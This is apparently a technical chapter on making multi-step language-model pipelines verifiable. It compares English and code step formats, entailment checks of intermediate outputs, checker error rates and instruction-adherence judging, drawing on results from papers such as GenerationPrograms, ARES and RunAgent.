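Someone who wants both English and code can also put them side by side. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), a language model breaks a question into smaller questions, writes them as comments, and writes code beneath them. An ordinary interpreter or solver then runs the code. This suits a question that GenerationPrograms cannot express, namely when the Marsh Lane pool will reopen:

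```
# In which month did the pool close?
closed = 3
# In which month will it reopen if repairs take five months?
reopens = closed + 5
```

The result is 8, or August. A reader can check the addition and see the assumption that repairs began immediately, which was hidden when a single `fusion` call did the reasoning.

The Python interpreter skips the comments, so they can't affect the calculation, whereas an instruction in GenerationPrograms is part of the module's prompt and can change the output. If the comment mentioned four months, the result would still be 8. The comments may have helped the model write the right code, since it wrote each one just before the line it describes.

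CoRE, which Xu, Li and colleagues describe in *AIOS Compiler* (2024), takes nearly the opposite approach. Its programs consist of numbered steps in English, each with a type, an instruction and a link to the next step. A language model interprets the steps, including those that choose between two branches. People who don't write code can read and edit these programs. But the model alone determines what a step means, so the same sentence could produce different behavior with another model. If a step is "Continue if the pool is likely to reopen soon", a reader can see the criterion but not how the model interpreted "soon".

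### The case for steps that can be run

The argument for code centers on the vagueness of words like "soon". Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) argue in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* that a description of an intermediate step should be an assertion, a true-or-false test that a computer evaluates while the program runs.

Their example is a program that merges overlapping intervals. It should first sort the intervals by where they start, but a bug makes it sort them by where they end. Given the intervals 10–20 and 1–100, it puts 10–20 first and then extends it to 10–100, when the correct result is 1–100.

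An English description of the step might be "The intervals should be sorted before merging." A person or model comparing this sentence with the trace could easily approve the step because the intervals are sorted, even though they are sorted by the wrong number. The assertion checks that each interval's start is no greater than the next one's. It fails immediately because 10 is greater than 1, which shows that the program went wrong at this step.

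The argument for code is strong for any property that has an exact test. A sentence can be ambiguous without anyone noticing, but a programmer writing an assertion has to decide, for example, which number a sort uses. Software can also evaluate the assertion on every run without paying for another model call or trusting another model's judgment.

But writing good assertions is difficult. Le-Anh and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder models to add assertions to correct programs. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of the assertions could run, but they held on correct runs only 63% of the time. They caught 26% of faulty copies of the programs, each with one changed line. Some assertions are useless because they can never fail, such as a test that a list has at least zero items. They are like instructions that the module would have followed anyway.

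Le-Anh and colleagues then trained the models on assertions that had held on correct programs and failed on faulty ones. After this training, the 32B model's assertions held on correct runs 81% of the time and caught 68% of the faulty copies. This is a large improvement, but an assertion can still fail because it is itself wrong, so someone has to check each failure.

They also compared assertions with HoarePrompt, an earlier method in which a model describes the program's state in English at intermediate points. The models had to judge whether programs were correct and repair faulty programs written by people. The first measure below is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect judgments and 0 for chance. The second is the share of bugs for which at least one of three attempted repairs passed every test.

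| Qwen2.5-Coder model | Judging, English | Judging, assertions | Repair, English | Repair, assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.310 | 0.307 | 11.1% | 19.0% |
| 14B | 0.366 | 0.384 | 28.9% | 30.1% |
| 32B | 0.455 | 0.493 | 35.8% | 33.3% |

English was marginally ahead for judging with the smallest model, and ahead for repair with the largest. On a model's first repair attempt, assertions always did best, but by less than one percentage point. Their clearest advantage was lower token use. Assertions used about 1.3 million tokens for the judging test, while HoarePrompt used between 61 and 68 million.

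The comparison also gives assertions an advantage, because Le-Anh and colleagues trained the models to write assertions but only prompted them to write English conditions. Some of the difference may therefore come from training. A fair test of the two formats would train a model for each.

Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) make a related argument for code in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, using visual puzzles. A Bongard problem has six drawings that share a property and six that don't, and the solver must state the rule that separates them. A model's stated rule might be that one group contains spirals, while the model relies on some other feature of the drawings. If the rule is a program and that program sorts the drawings, the stated rule determines the result.

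To compare the formats, Langenfeld and colleagues gave models the correct rule in words, along with five labeled pairs of drawings, and asked them to label a sixth pair. In the language version, the models reasoned in words. In the program version, they wrote Python programs to classify the drawings, and an optimizer chose numerical limits, such as how long a shape must be to count as "elongated". Accuracy by problem type was as follows.

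| Type of problem | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, language | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, programs | GPT-4o, language | GPT-4o, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 90.4% | 85.8% | 86.7% | 77.3% |
| Number | 87.8% | 75.6% | 79.4% | 68.9% |
| Sameness | 84.5% | 89.3% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Size | 97.2% | 93.1% | 93.1% | 87.5% |
| Spatial relations | 74.4% | 79.2% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

Language did better than programs in all five categories with GPT-4o and in three with Claude. The two methods made different mistakes, so combining them helped. Claude scored 83.5% overall with language, 82.1% with programs and 86.5% with both. When Claude had to find the rules itself, adding the combined checker raised the number of problems it solved from 44 to 51, compared with 47 for the average person. The gap between language and programs may be smaller with current models, since both of these models are now old and Claude,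 the better programmer of the two, lost less by switching to code.

The program determines the label exactly, but it is only a translation of the English rule. To test for "elongated", a program has to measure some property of the shape and compare it with a limit that fits ten example drawings. It can fit all ten and still apply a different rule. This may be why the combined system did worse than language alone on Claude's number problems (83.3% compared with 87.8%). It used programs whenever one classified at least 90% of the examples correctly, and some of those programs may have fitted by accident.

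### Two styles of program for video

The video experiment by Wan, Wang and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing styles within one planner-and-module system. Their terminology can be confusing because they use "declarative" and "imperative" in two senses.

"Imperative" and "declarative" each have two meanings here. When they describe a program's style, imperative means the code-like logic style, and declarative means the narrative style, whose steps return English text. When they describe how evidence is found, declarative means that the planner gives the time ranges, and imperative means that it leaves them to the search tool. The names of the four variants use only the evidence meaning, so "Logic Declarative" is a program in the imperative style whose planner gives the time ranges.

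All four variants were less accurate than a single call but better grounded. Letting a tool search for the evidence improved grounding by 2.1 points for logic programs and 3.3 points for narrative ones.

The logic style did better than the narrative style whichever way the program found its evidence. Logic programs led by 3.4 points on grounding and 5.3 on accuracy when the planner gave the times, and by 2.2 and 1.4 points with the search tool. The narrative programs' main strength was completeness. With the search tool, they cited evidence for 99.0% of the sentences that needed it, and that evidence fully supported 80.7% of the individual facts, compared with 79.9% for logic programs. But their precision was 71.2%, compared with 77.7% for logic programs, so more of their citations were unnecessary or wrong. Wan, Wang and colleagues call this output "chatty" because it mentions nearly everything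 in the scene, relevant or not.

They also suggest that declarative programs keep a run on track by specifying facts to check instead of giving open-ended instructions. Their results support this only for the logic style. The narrative program with times from the planner had the lowest accuracy.

The test is so small that a lead of 5.3 points is only about five questions. It also doesn't fully separate instructions from code, because both styles can use the same core functions, including the two that take English instructions. Every variant also had an automatic check on each step's output, which the single call lacked, so the format may not account for all of the grounding gain.

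The grounding score rates the citations in the response, not how easily a reader can follow the steps that led to that response. Wan, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a logic program's intermediate results can be hard to interpret, since a step may return only a count or a true-or-false value. A reader can compare a narrative step's output, such as "the singer holds a high note at the end of the verse", with the video, but a logic step that returns 3 leaves them nothing to compare unless the program also keeps the three moments it counted.

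### Mixing formats in one program

A pipeline can mix formats. The pool system could filter its table with SQL and work out the reopening date in Python, but give `merge` an English instruction because there is no exact test for a well-merged sentence.

A step that has an instruction could also have an assertion. The instruction for `compress` was to keep the reason for the closure and drop the date. Code can easily test that "3 March" is missing from the output. Testing for the reason is harder, because a search for "cracks in the roof beams" would reject a good sentence about damaged roof timbers, so a person or a model has to judge that part.

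| Format of a step | What a reader can see | What the reader still has to check | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers only, as in *Summarization Programs* and Chain-of-Table | Which inputs the step used | Why it used them, and which part of a long input mattered | The inputs are short, or the operation has only one sensible result |
| Identifiers with an instruction, as in GenerationPrograms | The inputs and what the planner wanted from them | Whether the module did what the planner asked | The step rewrites or merges text, and several different outputs would be acceptable |
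| English translated into a query, as in Plan-of-SQLs | The intention, the exact rule and the rows it selected | Whether the query matches the English | The step filters or counts rows in a tidy table, and some readers don't know SQL |
| Code with English comments, as in Faithful Chain-of-Thought | The exact calculation | Whether the comments describe the code, and whether its starting values are right | The step involves arithmetic, dates or formal logic |
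| English interpreted by a model, as in CoRE | The whole procedure in ordinary language | How the model understood each step | People who don't program have to write or edit the procedure, and errors are cheap |
| An assertion added to a step | Whether the result passed a particular test | Whether the test is correct, and everything it leaves out | The result has a property that code can test exactly |

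## Checking a step's output against its sources

Modules such as `compress`, `paraphrase` and `merge` return newly written sentences, so any of them can introduce a claim that its inputs don't support. An entailment check on every step is the usual way to catch this. The harness has already stored each module's inputs and output, so it can run the check as it goes:

1. Start with a step whose inputs are all source sentences, such as `compress(S1)`.
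2. Ask an entailment model whether the inputs support the output.
3. If they don't, run the module again and test the new output.
4. Pass the accepted output to the next module, and test that module's output against what it received.

For the pool program, this means comparing A with S1, B with S2, and C with A and B. Wan, Hirsch and colleagues call it "local attribution" when a step's inputs support its output.

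### From single steps to the finished sentence

Together, these checks can show whether S1 and S2 support C, which is what a reader wants to know, although no single check tests this directly. If S1 entails A, S2 entails B, and A and B together entail C, then C is true whenever S1 and S2 are. The same reasoning works for a tree of any depth, as long as every step passes.

This holds for strict entailment, but practical checks are looser. According to S2, engineers expect repairs to take about five months. One step might change this to "Repairs will take five months", and the next might change that to "The pool will be shut for five months". A lenient checker could accept each change, even though together they turn an estimate for the repairs into a fact about the closure.

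The checker's verdicts may also be inconsistent. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) describes a test for this. If a model accepts that "Jo knows that Ann and Bob left" entails "Ann and Bob left", and that "Ann and Bob left" entails "Ann left", it should also accept that the first sentence entails the last. Entailment is transitive by definition, but a trained model has to learn this property.

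The finished sentence is therefore also worth testing directly against its cited sources. This result can differ from the step-level result in either direction. If `compress` adds a false date and `merge` drops it, a step fails but the finished sentence is fine. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) makes a similar distinction for logical derivations, which can establish their conclusions even though some steps don't follow from the premises cited for them.

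### How errors accumulate

Wan, Hirsch and colleagues checked their modules with AutoAIS, which uses an 11-billion-parameter model trained on natural language inference data. On ASQA, it accepted 85.0% of `compression` outputs and 90.4% of `fusion` outputs. Suppose a program compresses two sentences and then fuses the results. If failures are independent and these rates apply at every position in the tree, the probability that all three steps pass is

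0.850 × 0.850 × 0.904 = 0.65

With the LFQA rates of 91.7% and 96.3%, it is 0.81.

Independence is a convenient assumption here, but failures might cluster in difficult passages, which would leave more trees with no failures. Without the assumption, the ASQA rates only place the probability between 0.60 and 0.85.

Most ASQA programs are probably shallower than this. AutoAIS accepted 85.8% of all steps, and the cited sentences fully supported 85.3% of finished sentences. The second figure would probably be much lower if three-step trees were common, so most trees may contain just one call, like those in the program on religious education.

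In deeper trees, a step can pass its check and still be wrong because of an earlier mistake. If `paraphrase` changes "five months" to "five weeks" and `merge` copies it correctly, C passes its check against A and B. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "accumulation error" for a step that is valid in itself but rests on a wrong premise. The paper's method uses a model to identify which earlier steps each step depends on, and checks the step's logic against only those. It then marks every step that depends on a faulty one. This improved the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. A planner-and-module system already records these dependencies in its argument lists, so a model doesn't need to infer them.

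*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to uncertain steps. Its method, ARES, runs many trials. In each trial, it keeps each claim as a premise with a probability equal to the entailment model's score for that claim, then scores the next claim using only the premises it kept. A claim's final score is its average score across the trials.

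For example, suppose B has a 0.6 probability of following from S2, and C has a 0.9 probability of following if B is available and 0.1 if it isn't. The score for C is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, whereas treating B as certain would give 0.9. For a chain of ten derived claims, 265 trials per step are enough to put every estimate within 0.1 of its true value with 90% probability.

You et al. tested this on artificial proofs with a missing rule. In one proof, a step uses a rule that doesn't exist to derive SG, and the next step applies a real rule to SG. A checker that accepted all earlier claims as premises caught the invented rule but gave the next step a perfect score. Across these proofs, with GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, that checker had an F1 (averaged over finding sound and unsound steps) of 0.491, while ARES had 0.903. The advantage was much smaller on two benchmarks of more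 natural reasoning (0.640 to 0.596 and 0.708 to 0.699). You et al. say that errors propagate less in those datasets and that the labels don't always mark propagated errors.

A short text program probably doesn't need hundreds of trials. The harness can check the steps from the leaves up and treat everything above a failed step as unverified until that step is repaired.

### Repairing the steps that fail

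When a step failed, Wan, Hirsch and colleagues ran its module five more times with more randomness and kept the first output that passed AutoAIS. For comparison, they generated five complete ALCE answers to each question and kept the one with the highest AutoAIS score. The attribution scores below are for sentence-level citations.

| Method | ASQA attribution F1 | LFQA attribution F1 | Seconds per LFQA question |
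|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 79.4 | 82.8 | 12.7 |
| Programs with repaired steps | 83.4 | 85.5 | 14.5 |
| ALCE | 54.2 | 54.0 | 3.7 |
| ALCE, best of five answers | 77.9 | 69.3 | 30.0 |

Repairing steps added 1.8 seconds per question, while resampling whole ALCE answers added about 26 seconds. Repairs took little time because only 4.5% of LFQA steps needed them and each retry involved a few sentences. The repairs barely changed the programs' correctness scores.

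Wan, Hirsch and colleagues report that resampling lowered ALCE's correctness on both datasets. On LFQA it clearly fell, from 39.9 to 36.3. On ASQA they report a drop from 44.0 to 43.2, but 44.0 is ALCE's score when it cites whole documents. The attribution scores in that comparison use sentence citations, and with those ALCE scored 42.3 before resampling, so correctness may have risen slightly.

Most steps that failed still failed after retries. The share of ASQA steps that passed rose from 85.8% to 87.7%, so retries fixed about 13% of the failures. On LFQA the share rose from 95.5% to 97.2%, so they fixed about 38%. These are rough estimates, since ASQA attribution recall rose by 4.0 points, more than twice the rise in passing steps.

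A low repair rate makes sense if the problem is in the module's input, because each retry uses the same sentences and instruction. If the instruction is to explain why examining other cultures matters and the source sentence doesn't address this, resampling can't produce an output that both follows the instruction and is supported by the source. The planner would have to choose another sentence or change the instruction.

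If all five retries fail, the system keeps the first one, so the unsupported text still reaches the answer. A stricter harness could copy the source sentence unchanged, since every sentence entails itself, or leave the bullet out.

### When one model selects and scores

AutoAIS selected the repairs on both datasets and also calculated the final attribution scores on ASQA, so some of the improvement on ASQA may come from selecting outputs that AutoAIS happens to accept. On LFQA, GPT-4o calculated the final scores because the documents were too long for AutoAIS.

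Retries give a checker more chances to accept an unsupported output. Suppose a checker accepts one unsupported output in five, and a module can produce only unsupported outputs for a particular step. If the checker's errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one of five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The small number of repairs on ASQA suggests that AutoAIS's verdicts on similar outputs are far from independent. Still, passing after a retry is weaker evidence that an output is supported than passing on the first attempt.

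Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, studied this problem in machine translation by using a learned quality metric, COMET, to choose among 20 candidate translations from English to Chinese. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 for the model's default output to 88.4, but chrF, which measures character overlap with a reference translation, fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Choosing with COMET also inflated its scores relative to human ratings. Choosing with BLEURT, a related metric, inflated COMET's scores too, but less.

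The LFQA gain of 2.7 points is therefore better evidence for module-level repair than the ASQA gain of 4.0. It isn't entirely independent, because AutoAIS and GPT-4o may make some of the same mistakes. The overlap probably helped ALCE more than the programs on ASQA, since ALCE's resampling picked whichever of five answers had the highest AutoAIS score. A direct test would have people compare the repaired steps with the originals without knowing which were which.

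### Content that enters through the instruction

GenerationPrograms automatically attaches citations to a module's output, but the cited sentences may not support that output. One reason is that the module also receives an instruction, which the planner wrote after reading all the documents. The instruction can therefore introduce content that the cited sentences lack.

Suppose the planner writes:

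```
B = paraphrase(S2, instruction="Say that repairs to the Marsh Lane pool will last until August.")
```

The module returns "Repairs to the Marsh Lane pool should last until August", and the harness cites S2, which contains neither the pool's name nor any date. The name comes from S1, and the planner calculated "August" while writing the instruction. The module only copied both into its output.

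An entailment check against S2 should catch this if the checker isn't given the instruction. If an engineer uses the module's full prompt as the source text, the instruction will count as support for whatever it introduced. The check also has to happen at this step, because once B contains "August", `merge` can repeat it and pass a check against A and B.

A second search through all the documents can help find where the unsupported content came from. S1 contains "Marsh Lane", so the harness can add S1 as a citation. No sentence contains "August", so that claim needs a visible calculation, a new source or removal. The planner or module could also have supplied a fact from memory, in which case there may be no document that supports it.

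*InteGround* (2025) found that large language models used as checkers often accept incomplete evidence because they fill the gaps from their own knowledge. If a source says only that a river starts in Pittsburgh and the output adds "Pennsylvania", such a model may accept the addition even though the source doesn't include it. Dedicated natural language inference models were more conservative. Adding their predictions to the language model's prompt made the language model more conservative too, but somewhat reduced overall performance.

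### How often checkers are wrong

Wan, Hirsch and colleagues report 78.1% agreement with people for the GPT-4o judge that scored LFQA answers, not for AutoAIS, which checked the steps. That figure is based on 50 examples, so its sampling error is about 11 percentage points in either direction.

The sample also contained 25 verdicts of "supported" and 25 of "unsupported", although real outputs pass much more often than they fail. If people agreed with 24 of the "supported" verdicts and 15 of the "unsupported" ones, overall agreement would be 78%, and 4% of the accepted statements would be wrong. With those two numbers reversed, agreement would still be 78%, but 40% of the accepted statements would be wrong. Anyone who relies on a checker therefore needs separate agreement rates for each verdict.

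Other recent comparisons give broadly similar figures. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested checkers on about 3,000 claims from biographies. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, agreed with the human labels 83.1% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 84.3% and at much lower cost. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested newer language models, including GPT-5.2, and found that they agreed with one annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of 102 claims. Two people who labeled 49 of those claims agreed on 87.8% of them, so some of the disagreement is about how much support a claim needs. GPT-5.2, for example, rejected 12 claims that the annotator considered supported. Checking claims about video is harder. The best checker that Wan, Wang and colleagues tested reached an F1 of 73.1 against human labels.

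Benchmark labels also contain mistakes. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. When they corrected the errors and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine checkers, scoring 81.2 compared with 86.0 for the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the language models improved when their prompts included worked examples.

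These scores may overstate how well a checker would work in a pipeline. Seo and colleagues first removed about 42% of the original examples because the statements were too vague to verify alone, such as one that began "This is not considered" without showing what "This" meant. A module that works on isolated sentences can easily produce such statements, and the checker still has to judge them.

People also make mistakes when they check support. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human judges on answers from 45 systems. Both rated whether a passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support, and they agreed on 56% of 6,742 sentence-and-passage pairs. GPT-4o was more lenient, choosing "no support" for 1,211 pairs, while people chose it for 2,338.

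Another person then reviewed a sample of the disagreements without seeing either verdict, and agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original human judge 31% of the time. Some human judges had missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of the answer sentence, or rated a passage as partial support when it only shared the sentence's theme. A program step is easier to judge because its inputs are short, but these benchmarks don't measure how much easier.

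A second language model may not help much. When Llama 3.1 405B judged the same sample of disagreements, it tended to agree with GPT-4o. GPT-4o may often have been right, or the two models may share biases, such as favoring "partial support".

### What a flag is worth

Errors may be rare in a good pipeline, so even an accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it examines 1,000 steps, of which 5% are wrong. If it catches 80% of the wrong steps and mistakenly flags 10% of the good ones, it flags 40 wrong steps and 95 good ones.

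| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good steps | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged steps (30%) contain real errors. Acceptances are much more reliable, since only 10 of the 865 accepted steps (1.2%) are wrong.

False alarms also inflate the reported failure rate. In this example, the checker would reject 13.5% of steps when only 5% are wrong. AutoAIS rejected 14.2% of the ASQA steps, and with the same rates of detection and false alarms, only about 6% would be wrong. False alarms could help explain why so few retries succeeded, because a checker that rejects one good sentence may well reject similar versions of it. The invented rates can't apply to LFQA, where AutoAIS flagged only 4.5% of steps.

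A false alarm wastes little computation if it only triggers five more attempts by a small module. It wastes more effort if a person has to review every flagged step, since 95 of the 135 reviews would find nothing wrong. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce that work but let more errors through. To choose a threshold, an engineer needs people to label a random sample of the pipeline's own steps, including accepted ones.

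### How much text a citation should cover

A checker can reject a good output because its citation is too narrow. In an example from *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, the cited sentence names Alberic III, but the relationship stated in the answer appears in the sentences that follow. The answer is correct, but the cited sentence doesn't support it, whereas a citation to the whole paragraph would.

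To measure this effect, Wang, Zhang and colleagues divided documents into blocks of 1 to 32 sentences and asked models to cite the blocks. They compared only statements that cited similar total amounts of text. Blocks of four to eight sentences gave the best citation F1 in 12 of 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text. For Llama 3.3 70B, statements citing 8 to 15 sentences had an F1 of 0.372 with single-sentence blocks and 0.667 with eight-sentence blocks.

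Their scoring somewhat favors large blocks, because a block counts as relevant if any part of it is relevant. But that can't explain the recall results, which they judged on all the cited text together. In 15 of the 16 combinations, recall peaked below the largest available block size.

These models generated their citations while writing, whereas GenerationPrograms cites whatever the planner passed to the modules. Missing context is a similar problem, though, and it affects the module as well as the checker. Wan, Hirsch and colleagues note that modules could take whole paragraphs as arguments if the system tracked the sentences inside them. The module would then have more context, but its output could also draw on more of the passage, and the trace would no longer show which sentence the planner selected.

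It is also unclear which citation size is easiest for people to check. Wang, Zhang and colleagues didn't measure this, but while labelling 200 statements they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences. With blocks of 16 or more sentences, most of the work was finding the relevant part. A system could give the module and checker a few neighbouring sentences for context and highlight the one the planner selected. If a neighbouring sentence provided the support, the check should record this so that the harness can add that sentence to the citation.

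## Checking a step's output against its instruction

An output can pass every support check and still not follow the planner's instruction. In the Ohio River program, for example, the second step, `fusion(S3, S17)`, came with an instruction to describe the river's length and endpoint. Wan and colleagues print the module's output, a sentence that breaks into six parts.

| Part of the output | Source | Did the instruction cover it? |
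|---|---|---|
| The Ohio is the largest tributary to the Mississippi | S17 | No |
| It flows southwesterly | S3 | No |
| It is 981 miles long | S3, S17 | Yes |
| It starts where two rivers meet in Pittsburgh | S3 | No |
| It ends at Cairo, Illinois | S3, S17 | Yes |
| It lies on the boundary of the Midwestern and Southern United States | S3 | No |

The sources support all six parts of the sentence, so an entailment check should pass it, though a strict reader might object to the boundary because the word order could mean that only Cairo lies on it. But the instruction covers only two of the six parts. The extra material also repeats the starting point, which the previous sentence had already given.

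The module kept four facts that nobody requested and also omitted one about the river's endpoint. According to S3, the river flows into the Mississippi at Cairo, and the reference answer includes this. The output mentions the Mississippi only in describing the Ohio as its largest tributary.

The most likely cause is the module's standing prompt, which requires `fusion` to merge similar information "while ensuring that all differences are retained." S3 and S17 overlap on the length and the endpoint. The differences between them are the start, the direction, the boundary and the tributary status, which are the four extra facts. The `compression` step in the same program was instructed to focus on the starting point, and its output contains nothing else. Its standing prompt is about making a sentence shorter, which mostly agrees with that instruction. One example of each module doesn't prove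 the cause, but an engineer could reasonably start by changing the `fusion` prompt to retain only the differences that matter to the instruction.

Catching this kind of failure requires a separate adherence judge, which, unlike a support checker, needs the instruction as input. The judge has to check both that the output does everything the instruction requires and that it adds nothing else. A checklist drawn from the instruction would contain "gives the length" and "gives the endpoint", and the Ohio sentence passes both. To find the additions, the judge has to check whether the instruction covers each claim in the output.

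### Which instructions have a test

Some instructions are much easier to check than others.

| Kind of instruction | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Countable limit | "One sentence" | Count with ordinary code |
| Required content | "Keep the reason for the closure" | Ask a judge whether the output gives the reason |
| Excluded content | "Drop the date" | Search for "3 March", then ask a judge about rewordings such as "early this month" |
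| Vague verb | "Emphasize", "highlight" | No agreed test |

Many instructions mix these kinds. For example, "One sentence, with the reason first" contains a countable limit, some required content and an order. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for model judges, sorts 653 constraints by the kind of judgment needed to verify them, and about one in ten falls into more than one category.

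"Focus on" is a particularly ambiguous phrase. It could mean "include nothing else", which is how `compression` applied it in the Ohio program, or "give this the most space". A planner can write "only" to specify the stricter meaning.

When an instruction has no clear test, a compliance score can also overstate how well a model follows it. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports scores close to 1.0 for constraints such as "Clear purpose" and "Use positive language". Most competent answers probably have a clear purpose anyway, so these scores may be weak evidence that the models followed the instruction. Scores varied widely for a constraint to structure the text as lists with dashes. Llama 3 models scored 0.97 to 0.99, Qwen3 scored 0.34 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.07.

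### Rewriting "emphasize" as yes-or-no items

One way to check a vague instruction is to replace it with several questions that each have a yes-or-no answer. In the program on religious education, the instruction for merging S15 and S16 was to emphasize how exploring diverse cultures develops empathy and critical thinking. It could become this list:

1. Is the output one sentence?
2. Does it mention empathy?
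3. Does it mention critical thinking?
4. Does it present both as results of exploring diverse cultures?
5. Does it make both more prominent than any other benefit?

The printed output passes the first four items but fails the fifth. It names four benefits (appreciating other viewpoints, empathy, critical thinking and brainstorming solutions) and gives each a few words, so empathy and critical thinking get no more emphasis than the other two. Without the fifth item, a judge would have approved the sentence.

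The fifth item is also the hardest to judge, because someone has to decide what makes a benefit prominent. "Does it name both before any other benefit?" is easier to answer, but a sentence could pass by mentioning them early and then spending most of its length on something else. "Does it leave out all other benefits?" is easier still, but "emphasize" normally allows other benefits in a lesser role. Both questions are clearer tests, but they change the instruction. The list also doesn't test whether the sentence reads well, so a stilted sentence could pass every item.

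The planner is probably the best choice to write these items because it has the user's question. If it writes them along with the instruction, they become part of the program, and a reader can see what "emphasize" is supposed to mean. A separate model that writes them afterwards has to guess the intended meaning.

Relying on the easiest checklist items is also risky. Reinforcement learning often uses simple, program-checked constraints as rewards, and *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) warns that this can push models away from the main task. Its benchmark therefore scores both the main task and the constraints. A harness that retries a module until its output passes a checklist could have a milder version of the same problem, so the checklist should cover the step's purpose as well as its word limit.

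### How RunAgent checks each step

*RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs checks of this kind after every step. Its plans are numbered steps in English, with a few reserved keywords for branches, jumps and loops. The loop keyword, FORALL, exists because models asked to process every item in a set often process only some of them. A run goes as follows:

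1. Before any step runs, a model reads the task and writes a list of constraints. Each constraint must contain exactly one requirement, so the model has to split anything joined by "and". Users can add their own constraints and rubrics.
2. For each step, a model decides whether an existing tool should carry it out. If none fits, another call chooses between new Python code and a language model. The plan's author can settle this in advance with a prefix such as PYTHON.
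3. After the step runs, RunAgent checks the output's format and meaning. If this check fails, it runs the step again with the error in the prompt.
4. A model decides whether the output commits the plan to anything. If the step only gathered facts or listed options, RunAgent skips the constraints.
5. Otherwise, a model selects the relevant constraints. For each one, one call explains whether the output violates it, and another call turns the explanation into yes or no.
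6. A violation leads to another attempt, with the constraint and the explanation in the prompt. When the attempts run out, a fallback model carries out the step, and its output goes through unchecked.

Srivastava and colleagues split the fifth step into two calls because a single call sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted its own reasoning. The call that writes the explanation receives a short summary of earlier results instead of the full task, because a model given the full task may start solving it instead of checking the output. The unchecked fallback is a weakness for anyone who reads the trace later, unless the log clearly marks the steps that used it.

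They tested RunAgent with GPT-4o on scheduling meetings, planning trips and three sets of university mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Calendar | Trips | Statistics | Calculus | Differential equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 58.3 | 3.1 | 72.2 | 70.7 | 50 |
| GPT-4o with the plan in its prompt | 46.9 | 6.7 | 70.8 | 65.9 | 42 |
| RunAgent without constraint checking | 75.4 | – | – | – | – |
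| RunAgent | 81.1 | 14.7 | 80.6 | 78.1 | 62 |

Giving GPT-4o the plan made it worse on every task except trip planning. Running the same plan through RunAgent raised accuracy on the calendar task by 34.2 points, of which constraint checking contributed 5.7. The rest came from some combination of running the steps separately, using code for steps that suit it, and checking format and meaning. On trip planning, GPT-4o with RunAgent still scored below Gemini 1.5 Pro alone, which reached 34.8%.

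The 5.7 points also don't measure whether outputs follow their steps' instructions, because RunAgent derives its constraints from the task. A typical constraint would be that the meeting must fall between 9:00 and 17:00. The check on meaning is the one that compares an output with its step's instruction, and Srivastava and colleagues report no run without it.

One of the printed RunAgent runs suggests that this check misses errors. The task is to find an hour on Monday when Michelle, Steven and Jerry are all free. The step that lists each person's free times shows Steven and Jerry as free at 9:00, although both are busy until 9:30. The next step has to identify the free slots that all three share. It returns 12:30–13:00 and 14:30–15:30 but omits 9:30–10:00 and 16:00–16:30, which are also free on all three calendars. The log records no error for either step. Both steps only list information,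 so RunAgent probably exempted them from the constraint check as well.

The final answer, 14:30 to 15:30, is correct because it is the only shared slot that lasts an hour. But the instruction was to find the shared slots, and the output contains only half of them. Someone who used that trace to arrange a half-hour call would see fewer options than there are.

### How often models follow several constraints at once

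Instruction-following benchmarks give a rough idea of how many violations such checks will have to catch. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on requests whose constraints accumulate over a conversation. Programs check format constraints, such as putting a keyword at an exact position, and model judges check semantic ones, such as keeping a persona or staying within a scope.

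On the format tasks, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint 48.4% of the time. Averaged over all 14 models, the success rate was 33.4% for tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Models did much better on semantic items, meeting 90.6% of them. But a task has 6.8 such items on average, and individual models met every item in 53.0% to 76.5% of tasks.

The success rate for each constraint stayed roughly level as the number of constraints grew, so a longer list mainly gives a model more chances to miss one. If a module meets each of three items 90.6% of the time, and the misses are independent, it meets all three 74% of the time, close to the 75.7% that Xu and colleagues measured for tasks with one to three semantic items. For tasks with 15 to 20 items, they measured 28.3%.

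These results favor short instructions on small steps. Dividing the work doesn't reduce the total number of requirements, since five steps with three requirements each still have 15 to meet, but it lets the harness find the step that missed one and rerun only that step.

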